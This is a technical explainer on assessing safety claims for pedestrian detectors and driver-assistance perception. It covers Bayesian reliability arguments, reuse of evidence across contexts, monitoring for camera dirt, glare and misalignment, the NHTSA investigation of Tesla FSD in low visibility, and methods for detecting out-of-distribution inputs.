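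Herd and colleagues first checked the method in a simulation of 5,000 cycles with eight situations, where it recovered the failure rates they had set. They then trained a YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 labelled driving images, and scored it on the 10,000 images of the validation set. Some of their results for people were:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty u |
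|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

(These figures count every labelled person in single images, so they are not comparable with the fleet's rates per encounter.)

The detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, a weakness hidden by the pooled recall of 0.653. Herd and colleagues treat this result mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict use, but it is stronger evidence of a weakness than this suggests. If the true recall in these conditions were 0.65, the chance of finding 5 or fewer of 22 people would be about 1 in 16,000. That calculation assumes the detections are independent, which they may not be, because the 22 people may come from only a handful of images.

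Combining the estimates for each situation gave the same overall recall as pooling, 0.653, because the weights came from the same images. The stated uncertainty was about 21 times as high, at 0.00174 against 0.00008. The higher figure corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of almost 25,000, which makes a 95% interval only about 4.6 times as wide, or roughly ±2.8 percentage points instead of ±0.6. For a safety case, the estimates for each situation are more useful than the wider interval, since engineers can reweight them when the mix of situations changes.

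To test what happens when conditions are wrongly identified, Herd and colleagues moved between 0% and 50% of the clear-day results into a harder situation. The estimates for the harder situation became more favourable, especially where it had few data of its own. They report that uncertainty also increased, so the error would not produce false confidence. But under their own equations, moving just 1% of the clear-day results (about 42 people) into the fog count raises estimated recall from 0.25 to 0.51 and lowers the uncertainty, u, from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate looks better supported than the right one. A fleet operator using this method needs a reliable way to identify rare conditions and should check by hand any good result recorded in them.

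The method also assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and never discounts old evidence, so a recent decline could go unnoticed after a year of good results. Herd and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and mention dark clothing at night as an example of failures that could cluster within one situation. Splitting the situations further requires much more evidence. Showing a miss rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence takes 598 independent encounters without a miss for each situation. If the fleet divided its encounters by light, rain, clothing and posture, with two values for each, it would have 16 situations and need almost 9,600 such encounters.

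### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

So far the calculations have used only test results. Engineers usually know more, for example from simulations or earlier versions. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, and then updates the prior with the test results. But a prior has to assign a probability to every possible miss rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. When misses are rare, these unsupported details can determine the result.

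Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only part of a prior. Suppose the fleet's engineers want to claim that release 4, a new detector that nobody has tried on site, misses no more than 0.5% of encounters.

The assessors first state a belief they can defend from simulations and experience with earlier releases, which is that they are 80% confident the miss rate is at most 0.1%. They don't specify how the 80% is distributed below 0.1%, or how the other 20% is distributed above it.

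Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the sensor's miss rate is at most 0.1%, and the claim is that the rate is at most 0.5%. The assessor then uses the prior that fits this belief and is worst for the claim. If the test produces no misses, that prior has just two points. It puts 80% of the probability at exactly 0.1%, because a test without misses is least likely at the highest of the good rates. It puts the other 20% just above 0.5%, because such a test is most likely at the lowest of the rates that violate the claim.

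Finally, they update this prior with the test. After n encounters without a miss, their confidence in the claim is at least

0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.995ⁿ)

Confidence reaches 95% after 389 encounters, compared with 598 without prior knowledge. If initial confidence were only 10%, it would take 1,282 encounters.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The claim to be supported was that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Conventional statistics require 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence in that claim. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476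 million.

A miss during testing sharply lowers confidence. Suppose the fleet's engineers also state that any detector of this kind will miss at least 0.01% of encounters, and the test of 389 encounters contains one miss. The worst prior now puts the 80% probability on a miss rate of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, because a detector that good should hardly ever miss anybody. Confidence falls from 95% to 35%, and restoring it takes about 730 more encounters without a miss.

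A prior that puts a detector's miss rate at either exactly 0.1% or just over 0.5% is the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. It does not represent what the assessor actually believes, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledge of such priors in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Anyone who finds the prior absurd can rule it out by adding a belief, but then has to produce evidence for that belief. This seems a fair way to divide the work between an engineer and a reviewer.

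The result is conservative only for the claim the prior was chosen for. The worst-case prior for "the miss rate is below 0.5%" is generally not the worst case for "the next 1,000 encounters will contain no miss". Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the prior for another claim leads to optimistic errors. No number of clean encounters can support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%, because the engineers stated no belief about lower rates.

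### Reusing evidence in a new context

Engineers often argue that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its service record is good enough to support a claim about its future behaviour. Zhao and colleagues note that standards such as IEC 61508, for safety-related electronic systems, and EN 50129, for railway signalling, allow such arguments. Herd and colleagues add that ISO 26262, for electronic safety in road vehicles, also allows them but does not explain how to build one for a learned component whose performance depends on its surroundings.

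A service record supports a future claim only if the configuration and conditions stay much the same, and if somebody would have noticed the failures. The fleet's year of 3.65 million encounters without an injury may not meet the last condition, because the separate laser scanner stops the vehicle when the detector misses a person. The clean record may therefore be due mainly to the scanner, and would not be enough for the operator to call the detector proven in use. Unless someone checks the detector's output against the people who were actually there, nobody knows how many it missed.

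When the context changes, assessors often either reuse the old record in full or discard it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). Conservative Bayesian inference lets them give the old record partial weight if they can state how confident they are that the new context is no worse than the old one.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how far past evidence supports a future claim for a car that moves from City A to City B. The car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, just enough to support the claim there. The same formula can be applied to release 4 of the fleet's detector if it passes 389 encounters without a miss and then moves to a second site.

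| Confidence that the new place is no worse | Further miles without a death, from Zhao and colleagues | Further encounters without a miss, for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 80 |
| 80% | 170 million | about 580 |

If the assessor is certain of how the two cities compare, the evidence from City A counts in full. One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80% confidence, the car needs more miles in City B than it needed in City A. Although this looks absurd, Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor could not ignore City A and start afresh, because that would need a strong prior belief about safety in City B itself. In their calculation, the assessor has such a belief only for City A, and a weaker one about how City B compares with it.

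A longer record in City A makes the car look safer there, which at first reduces the mileage needed in City B to support the claim. Eventually the record becomes so good that the most likely way for the claim to be false is that City A was unusually easy. The small initial doubt about the comparison between the cities then matters most, and the required mileage in City B rises again.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the approach to a vehicle that moves from autumn and winter into spring and summer. Their assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim to be supported is that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they report a worst-case confidence in this claim of 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000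 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

The published figures appear to be too high. A worst case cannot exceed the value for any prior that meets the stated conditions, and one such prior gives lower values. It assigns these probabilities:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
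| 10% | zero | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |

With this prior, confidence is 0.827 without the winter evidence and 0.847 with it, so 1,000 winter scenarios add about 2 percentage points, rather than the more than 5 published. The paper omits the proof, so the source of the difference is unclear. Its general conclusion that old evidence helps, with a benefit that levels off, still holds. However, the published numbers need recalculating before anyone uses them in a safety case.

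### Testing whether the new context is no worse

All of these results depend on the premise that the new context is no worse than the old. In the seasonal example, the evidence for this premise is that adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take this as grounds for 90% confidence, but give no rule for deriving that number from the two shares. Because the results are so much weaker at 80% confidence in the premise than at 99%, a reviewer should ask where the 90% came from.

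A smaller share of adverse scenarios does not guarantee fewer failures. Suppose the fleet's detector misses 1% of people in adverse conditions and 0.1% in ordinary ones. If the share of adverse encounters fell from 14% to 9%, the overall miss rate would fall from 0.23% to 0.18%. But if workers take off their orange jackets in the summer heat, and the miss rate in ordinary conditions rises to 0.2%, the overall rate would be 0.27%, making the premise false despite the better weather.

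The premise that future conditions are no worse than past ones also supports extrapolating only from harder conditions to easier ones. Evidence from a dark winter may support a claim about summer, but the fleet's validation, with 10% of encounters at night, cannot support a claim about December on this premise, because December is plainly worse. If engineers can choose when to test, this is a reason to test in the hardest season first.

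A good justification would start with the operational profile of both contexts. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares the mix of test scenarios with the mix expected in use, using the same measure that gave 0.3 for the fleet's change between day and night. Because the real mix is uncertain, the paper reports a range instead of a single value. It also counts combinations of conditions. If 40% of encounters are in the dark and 20% are in the rain, 8% would be in both if darkness and rain were independent, but 20% would be if it rained only at night.

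In the paper's numerical example, with 32 combinations and 1,600 scenarios, the distance between the test and real use is between 0.001 and 0.005. The counts used to estimate real use appear to be those of the test scenarios, which would guarantee such a close match. To apply the method, the fleet would need separate counts from the new site.

If the miss rate in each condition stays the same, the overall rate can change by at most the distance times the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The fleet's night rate could be as high as 2.6%, so even a distance of 0.05 could add 0.13 percentage points to the overall rate, which is more than the claim's margin of 0.11.

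The profile cannot show that the miss rate in each condition has stayed the same. To show that, the engineers need a sample of checked encounters from the new context, and reasons to believe that the hardware, the clothing and the definition of a pedestrian have not changed. Assumptions A1 to A8 mostly cover those reasons. The sample can be modest if it concentrates on the conditions with the least evidence. Fifty daylight encounters at the second site would add almost nothing to the existing 2,700, but 300 at night would double the night-time evidence.

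### What the record has to contain

The inference also depends on how detailed the records of past operation are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Some logs record which error occurred, while others record only that the monitor was wrong.

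Whether the log records the kind of error matters only once the monitor has made an error, but then it matters greatly. In one example, the assessor begins with 90% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes around 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one error. If the log does not record which of the two kinds of error occurred, about 10 billion more correct decisions restore the assessor's confidence to 95%. If the log does record the kind, and the assessor can set a minimum rate for each, it takes about 10 trillion more. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the two kinds together, no number of correct decisions is enough.

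More information leads to less confidence here because an assessor who has set no minimum for missed dangers cannot rule out that a good monitor never misses one and makes only false alarms. If so, a single missed danger would prove that the monitor is not good, and later successes could not undo the proof. An analysis that lumps the errors together leaves out this possibility, so its "conservative" answer is too optimistic. When the kinds of error are unknown, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the result for every possible split between them and using the lowest.

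A workshop log entry that reads only "detector fault" is too vague to support a claim about future behaviour. Each entry should include the software release, the condition, whether the detector missed a person or raised a false alarm, and how the correct answer was established. False alarms are especially hard to judge because braking changes what happens next. A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

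Salako and Muhammad also limit their results to periods between significant changes in the software or the environment. After each such change, the assessor has to argue again that the earlier evidence still applies.

### Extending the claim in stages

The initial claim can be limited to part of the fleet and part of the year. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about aircraft. An airliner type may fly 100 million times or more over its life, while the tests before certification might include only about 1,000 flights. Those tests cannot support a prediction for the type's whole life, but together with other evidence they may support one for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the larger record supports a claim for the next six months and a larger fleet.

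The site could begin with 5 of its 50 vehicles in September, before the nights grow long. They would have about 30,000 encounters in a month. If 10% of these were at night, there would be 3,000 night encounters, ten times as many as in validation. Someone would have to check the detector's output for these against the correct answers. If the detector missed 30 of the 3,000, the upper bound on the night miss rate would fall from 2.6% to about 1.4%. The engineers would know before December that they could not yet justify running at normal speed with 40% of encounters in the dark.

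## Detecting dirt, glare, misalignment and ageing in the sensor itself

All the calculations so far assume that the cameras stay in the condition they were in during validation. The fleet's detector missed 6 of 3,000 encounters in that test, which gave an upper bound of 0.39% on its miss rate. Mud on a camera changes the miss rate, and engineers can't calculate the new rate from the validation figures. Three assumptions in the claim for 2027 concern the camera's condition. A1 limits the blocked or washed-out part of the image to 5%, A2 limits misalignment to 0.5°, and A8 requires images at least as sharp as the worst in validation. The engineers need to find out quickly when one of these fails, usually while the vehicle is working.

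### Dirt, water and ice

Mud on a lens cover is too close to the camera to be in focus, so a speck appears as a dim, blurred patch much larger than itself. A pedestrian detector trained on clean images will often classify the patch as background and report no pedestrian there. Anyone behind the patch stays hidden in frame after frame, so the vehicle loses the protection that many images of the same person normally provide.

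Water drops cause a wider range of errors. Each drop acts as a small lens that distorts the shapes behind it, and at night it can spread a lamp's light into a bright smear. The model may then miss people or report people who are not there. Frost can blur the whole image.

The 5% limit in A1 would allow a patch large enough to hide a pedestrian. Suppose the camera produces images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and covers 60° from side to side. Someone 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 15 metres away, fills about 207 by 61 pixels, or 0.6% of the image. A patch at the limit would cover about eight times that area, yet a larger patch over the sky would do no harm. The engineers should therefore set a separate, much lower limit for the band of the image in which pedestrians appear.

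Lidar and radar send out their own signal, so dirt weakens it on the way out and again on the way back. If a film lets through 70% each way, 49% of the signal remains. The lidar echo from an object wide enough to catch the whole beam falls with the square of distance, so the maximum range drops to 70% of what it was. A radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the same loss leaves 84% of the range. Wet snow or thick mud can absorb far more than this film. Nearby objects still look normal in the data, but distant ones no longer appear.

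The simplest way to find dirt on a camera is to have software measure how much each pixel's brightness has varied over the last half minute of driving and mark the patches where it has hardly varied. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, so the pixels it covers change less than the others. This method doesn't work when the vehicle is standing still, and it misses a thin film that dulls the image evenly.

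A soiling classifier is a second learned model that divides the image into tiles and labels each one as clean, partly covered or opaque. It can work from a single frame, even on a parked vehicle, but training it takes many labelled images of dirty lenses. Natural examples are rare, so developers may smear lenses by hand or add artificial dirt to clean images. A classifier trained that way could do worse on cement dust at a real site, so they need to measure its miss rate there. A lidar can also detect dirt more directly, by measuring the part of each pulse that dirt on its window reflects straight back.

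### Glare, fog and dust

Low sun drives some pixels to their maximum value, which erases that part of the scene. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and adds stray light to the rest of the image, which reduces contrast. If a person in dark clothing has a brightness of 20 units and the wall behind has 40, the contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 33%. Adding 100 units of stray light to both reduces it to 8%, although both may still be well below the maximum. Dust on the lens increases the scattering, so a lens that passes inspection at noon may be nearly useless when the sun is low.

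Counting the pixels at maximum value detects only some of the effects of glare, so a monitor should also measure local contrast. Unlike most sensor problems, glare is partly predictable. Software can use the time and the vehicle's position and heading to calculate whether the sun will be in front of the camera after the next corner. Reflections from wet concrete or a steel roof are harder to predict.

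Fog reduces contrast with distance. If C₀ is the contrast of a person close to the camera, the contrast at distance d is roughly

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−3d / V)

where V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. The fleet's claim excludes visibility below 50 metres. At exactly 50 metres, a person 15 metres away keeps 41% of the original contrast, and a person 25 metres away keeps 22%. A validation done in clear air says little about either.

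Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the echo from 15 metres falls to roughly 17% of its strength in clear air. Droplets near the sensor also return echoes, which a model may mistake for an object. Fog hardly affects automotive radar because its wavelength of about 4 millimetres is hundreds of times the size of a typical droplet.

On a mapped site, software can estimate visibility by comparing the contrast of known landmarks at several distances with their contrast on a clear day. Dust makes this harder because a passing truck can raise it within a second, and an estimate averaged over a minute would not react until the truck had gone.

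### Shifted mountings and lost calibration

A system with a misaligned camera can detect every pedestrian and still misjudge where they are. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 metres above the ground, and software works out a person's distance from the height of their feet in the image. If a knock tips the camera down by 0.5°, the feet appear higher in the image. The software then places a person 15 metres away at 16.5 metres, and one 30 metres away at 36.4 metres. The vehicle brakes too late, even though the miss rate per image hasn't changed.

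A2 permits exactly this tilt. Paterson and colleagues wanted their stop-sign detector to report positions to within 1.2 metres, but a camera tilted as far as A2 allows would not meet that requirement at 15 metres. The fleet's engineers should derive the permitted angle from the permitted position error instead of choosing a round number.

Sideways rotation matters most when software combines a camera with lidar. A rotation of 0.5° shifts the camera's view by 13 cm at 15 metres and 35 cm at 40 metres. The box around a distant person may then line up with lidar points from the wall behind, so that the software places the person at the wall's distance.

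A workshop can check a camera's alignment with a target board. Between visits, an online calibration check can use the vehicle's motion. When the vehicle drives straight ahead, everything in the image appears to spread out from one point, which marks the direction of travel. If that point moves away from its calibrated position, the camera has probably turned. Bumps and braking disturb each measurement, so the check averages many of them. If single measurements scatter by 0.3°, the average of 100 independent ones scatters by 0.03°.

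A long average also responds slowly to a sudden knock, so it makes sense to run a short one alongside it. A heavy load that tilts the vehicle can look like a tilted camera. Both cause real distance errors, but only the tilted camera needs a mechanic.

### Failing parts and slow ageing

One dead pixel among two million rarely changes a detection. A frozen image is much worse, because if the camera keeps delivering an old frame of an empty road, the model correctly detects nobody in that frame even if someone is now on the road. A frame counter and a time stamp catch most such faults. Software can also check whether successive frames are identical, since electronic noise makes two real frames practically certain to differ.

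A failed lidar emitter matters more for distant objects. If the beams are 1° apart vertically, a person 1.7 metres tall intercepts six or seven of them at 15 metres but only two or three at 40 metres. Losing one beam leaves most of the nearby person's outline but perhaps half of the distant person's. An emitter that weakens without failing has a shorter range, and a test that only checks whether it still fires will not detect this.

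Start-up tests suit faults of this kind. The computer can read a built-in test pattern through the camera's electronics, check for dead rows and fire each laser in turn. But the results apply only to the moment of start-up, and a vehicle on a busy site may run all day without a restart. The test pattern also bypasses the lens, so it cannot reveal mud or blur.

Over years, lens covers haze over, adhesives creep and lasers lose power. A common measure of sharpness takes each pixel, subtracts four times its value from the sum of its four neighbours, and calculates the variance of the results across the image. Blur lowers the variance, but so does pointing the camera at a blank wall. The fleet therefore measures it every day at the depot, on the same printed target under the same lamps. A fixed reference also mattered at Cape Point, where only comparison with trusted measurements revealed how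 large the carbon dioxide sensors' errors had become.

### Comparing the camera with a second sensor

Each fleet vehicle already has a laser scanner that uses no learned model. If the scanner detects something the size of a person and the camera's model detects no one, one of them is probably wrong.

Comparing detections of pedestrians alone takes too long to reveal mud on a camera. Each vehicle has 200 encounters a day, or one about every seven minutes. If a dirty camera misses 20% of them, the first miss comes after 36 minutes on average, and that miss is the event the monitor should have prevented. A clean camera also misses somebody every two or three days, so one disagreement is weak evidence of dirt. Including posts, kerbs and parked vehicles makes the comparison faster, because a moving vehicle passes dozens of these a minute. However, the camera's software then has to detect these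 objects too, and detecting them well does not guarantee that it detects people.

Two sensors can also fail together. One splash may cover both the camera and the scanner, and fog weakens both, so both may wrongly show an empty road. Radar would be a better second sensor in fog, although it gives a coarser picture.

### Requirements for the detector of degradation

Once the claim about pedestrians depends on A1, the monitor that checks A1 is a safety function. If it misses a violation of A1, the vehicle drives at normal speed with a camera in a state that nobody has validated. The monitor therefore needs a minimum detection rate, a maximum detection time, and its own tests.

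The fleet's engineers can derive both numbers from the 0.5% limit. Suppose that an encounter has a 5% chance of finding the vehicle with a dirty camera, which misses 20% of people. With a clean camera, the miss rate may be as high as the upper bound of 0.39%. Without a monitor, the overall rate would be

0.95 × 0.39% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.37%

which is almost three times the limit. Now suppose the monitor makes the vehicle slow down or stop, and count the encounters after that as safe. To get back to 0.5%, the monitor has to act before 87% of the encounters that would otherwise happen with a dirty camera.

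That percentage combines detection and delay. Say a camera stays dirty for three hours on average before somebody cleans it. A monitor that detects every dirty lens could take up to 23 minutes on average to do so. If it misses one dirty lens in ten, it has only about 6 minutes on average for the others. A data sheet that gives a detection rate of 90% but not the delay therefore doesn't show whether the monitor is good enough.

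Testing the monitor takes many independent trials. In the trial proposed earlier, mechanics dirty the cameras of ten vehicles. If the monitor reacts on all ten, the lower bound on its detection rate at 95% confidence is only 74%. Showing a detection rate of at least 90% at the same confidence takes 29 independent trials without a failure, or 46 with one. Trials on ten lenses smeared with the same dirt on the same afternoon are hardly independent. The engineers also have to repeat the trials when a software update changes how the camera processes its images.

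A driver-assistance system has less time, because its monitor has to warn a person. If a driver takes four seconds to look up, understand an alert and start braking, a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres in that time. An alert that appears when the car is already inside a dust cloud may be correct but too late to help.

### The US investigation of Tesla's FSD

A long US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) centres on detection and warning time. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions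 such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA's evaluation originally covered how Tesla's cars respond to poor visibility in general. By the time it closed on 18 March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed the problem to the system that should detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. The closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that Tesla developed this system when it began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

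Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a reason for dropping radar. Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. That may be true on average and in clear air, but not necessarily in fog, where radar keeps working and a camera does not. Without radar, the car had no second kind of sensor to check the cameras' view of the road, so it relied more on the degradation detector.

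By March 2026 the count had risen from four crashes to nine, including one death. NHTSA reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, with alerts absent or too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The same loss of visibility may well have caused both the failure to alert in time and the failure to track or detect the vehicle.

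The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under NHTSA's standing order on crash reports seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the degradation detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

The "three of nine" figure is best read as evidence that the update did not address some kinds of failure. Even the manufacturer did not expect it to change six of the crashes, and said only that it "may have affected" the other three, not that it would have prevented them. The detector's success rate over all foggy or sunlit drives could be much higher than 33%, because NHTSA selected cases in which the cars crashed. Any drive on which the detector gave a timely warning and the driver took over would be missing from the list.

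The count of nine is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. NHTSA had already opened a separate audit into late crash reports in August 2025. Tesla attributed those delays to a data-collection problem that it said it had since fixed (NHTSA, 2025). NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for the next stage of the case. However, complaints are a poor way to count missed detections, because a driver who gets no warning and has no accident may never learn that the cameras were impaired.

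### From preliminary evaluation to engineering analysis

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the preliminary evaluation. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The new opening document, again titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to both the detector Tesla first deployed and the updated version, and adds six recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA still did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it.

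Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* says an upgrade of this kind means the agency has enough information to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. It does not mean the agency has found a defect in the cars. Press reports have blurred this distinction. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says the agency "found" a failure to warn drivers, whereas NHTSA wrote that the available data "raise concerns". NHTSA's later letter to Tesla still uses the term "alleged defect". Electrek is more accurate in describing an engineering analysis as the step that typically precedes a recall.

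NHTSA sent that letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), on 2 July. It contains 24 requests, and a reviewer could ask several of them, almost unchanged, about any degradation detector. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue the alert. For two versions of the detector, it asks for the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, the thresholds, and how many training and test images showed fog, glare or dust. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise.

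Some of NHTSA's requests concern what happens after detection. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and how Tesla tested whether drivers would still notice the alert. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any accompanying rise in missed detections.

A supervising driver can see thick fog without help, but a driver's eyes and a camera do not fail in the same conditions. In low sun, a driver wearing sunglasses may see the road well while the camera behind the windscreen is losing contrast. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. In its letter, the agency also quotes public statements that could lead drivers to believe FSD can handle such conditions, including Musk's post that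 FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether they are accurate.

### Tesla's position and the status in December 2026

Tesla says it has solved the problem of glare. In April 2025 an analyst asked Musk how cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera" because Tesla uses "direct photon count" (transcript in Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). He meant that the software reads the image sensor directly, bypassing the processor that normally turns the readings into a viewable picture. He said that this processing washes out the image and adds noise, and that without it the car can drive almost straight at the sun. He thought the system probably saw slightly better in fog than the average person.

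The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Ordinary image processing discards detail in very bright and very dark areas, and a model working from the raw readings could use it. But raw readings cannot recover detail where a pixel has already reached its maximum, and they still contain the stray light that a dusty windscreen scatters into the lens. Using them also does not remove the effect of fog. Musk gave no detection rates on the call. NHTSA has asked for the test results and an assessment of whether the method would have improved detection in each crash.

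Tesla (2026) says in its quarterly report for January to March that it routinely cooperates with regulators' requests and that, to its knowledge, no agency in any ongoing investigation has concluded that any wrongdoing occurred.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the details of each crash and all changes to the system. Answers about detection times and error counts were still due in August. Outsiders may not see the answers soon, since Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

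FSD V15 reached early-access users in November 2026, and Tesla says it chooses more appropriate speeds in bad weather (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). Tesla also claims 25 times fewer critical interventions by drivers, without giving the baseline. Neither claim shows what share of degraded conditions the monitor detects or how early it warns. As of 5 December 2026, EA26002 still appeared to be open, with no public sign of a recall or a defect finding.

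## Detecting inputs that the validation did not cover

A clean, well-aligned camera can still deliver images unlike any in the validation. The fleet's claim for 2027 includes assumption A4, that people on site look like those in the validation. Hardware checks cannot test this assumption, so software has to compare the camera's images with those used in the validation.

### One strange image or a changed stream

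Such a comparison can serve two tasks. Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a single image is unfamiliar, and it must finish while the vehicle still has time to brake. Input drift detection tests whether the images from the past days or weeks, taken together, differ from a reference set. It can run more slowly, but it needs many images.

A visitor in a silver heat-protection suit is an unfamiliar input, but one such suit among 70,000 encounters a week barely changes the overall statistics. Conversely, suppose 3% of people in the validation data wore dark blue overalls, and 40% do after a new contractor arrives. The stream has changed a great deal, but each image resembles some validation image, so an out-of-distribution detector should raise no alarm.

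Both tasks need a reference set, which for a safety case should be the validation images. Developers often use the training images instead, and the two sets can differ. If the training set contained dark blue overalls and the validation set did not, a monitor built on the training set would treat them as familiar, although nobody had measured the miss rate for people wearing them. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 synthetic training images for a runway detector against a written operating envelope. Only about 64% were inside it. They removed the rest, which would have led a monitor to treat conditions outside the envelope as normal.

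### How a single image gets a score

The cheapest score comes from the model's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw number z for each class, and a function called softmax turns these into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The score is the largest of these values. If the raw numbers for "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "background" are 4, 1 and 0, the score is 0.94. If they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3, the score is 0.45, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 flags the image. Scores from object detectors are harder to interpret. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that in YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, the confidence value combines the chance that an object is there with how well the box fits. A value of 50% could therefore mean that there is an even chance of a person being there, or that a person is certainly there but the box is badly placed.

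Distance methods use the list of numbers, called features, that the network computes just before its final answer. Engineers record the features of every reference image and calculate their means and spreads. For a new image, the monitor measures how far its features are from the means, in units of the spread. With two uncorrelated features f₁ and f₂, means m₁ and m₂, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance is

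d = √( ((f₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((f₂ − m₂)/s₂)² )

Suppose two features have means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. An image with feature values 3.5 and 6 has a scaled distance of 3.0 from the means, and one with values 2.5 and 9 has a scaled distance of 2.2. The second image is further from the means in the features' original units, but only because the second feature varies widely. The full version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlation between features.

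Reconstruction methods need a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it from that code. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild those well and others badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. If four pixels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 are rebuilt as 22, 39, 61 and 78, the score is 2.5. If 20, 200, 20 and 200 are rebuilt as 60, 150, 50 and 160, it is 1,650. Hodge and colleagues report that the method is less accurate near the boundary of the familiar data, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance computed on the short code can help. Images with little detail can also be easy to rebuild, so thick fog may get a low score even when it is unfamiliar.

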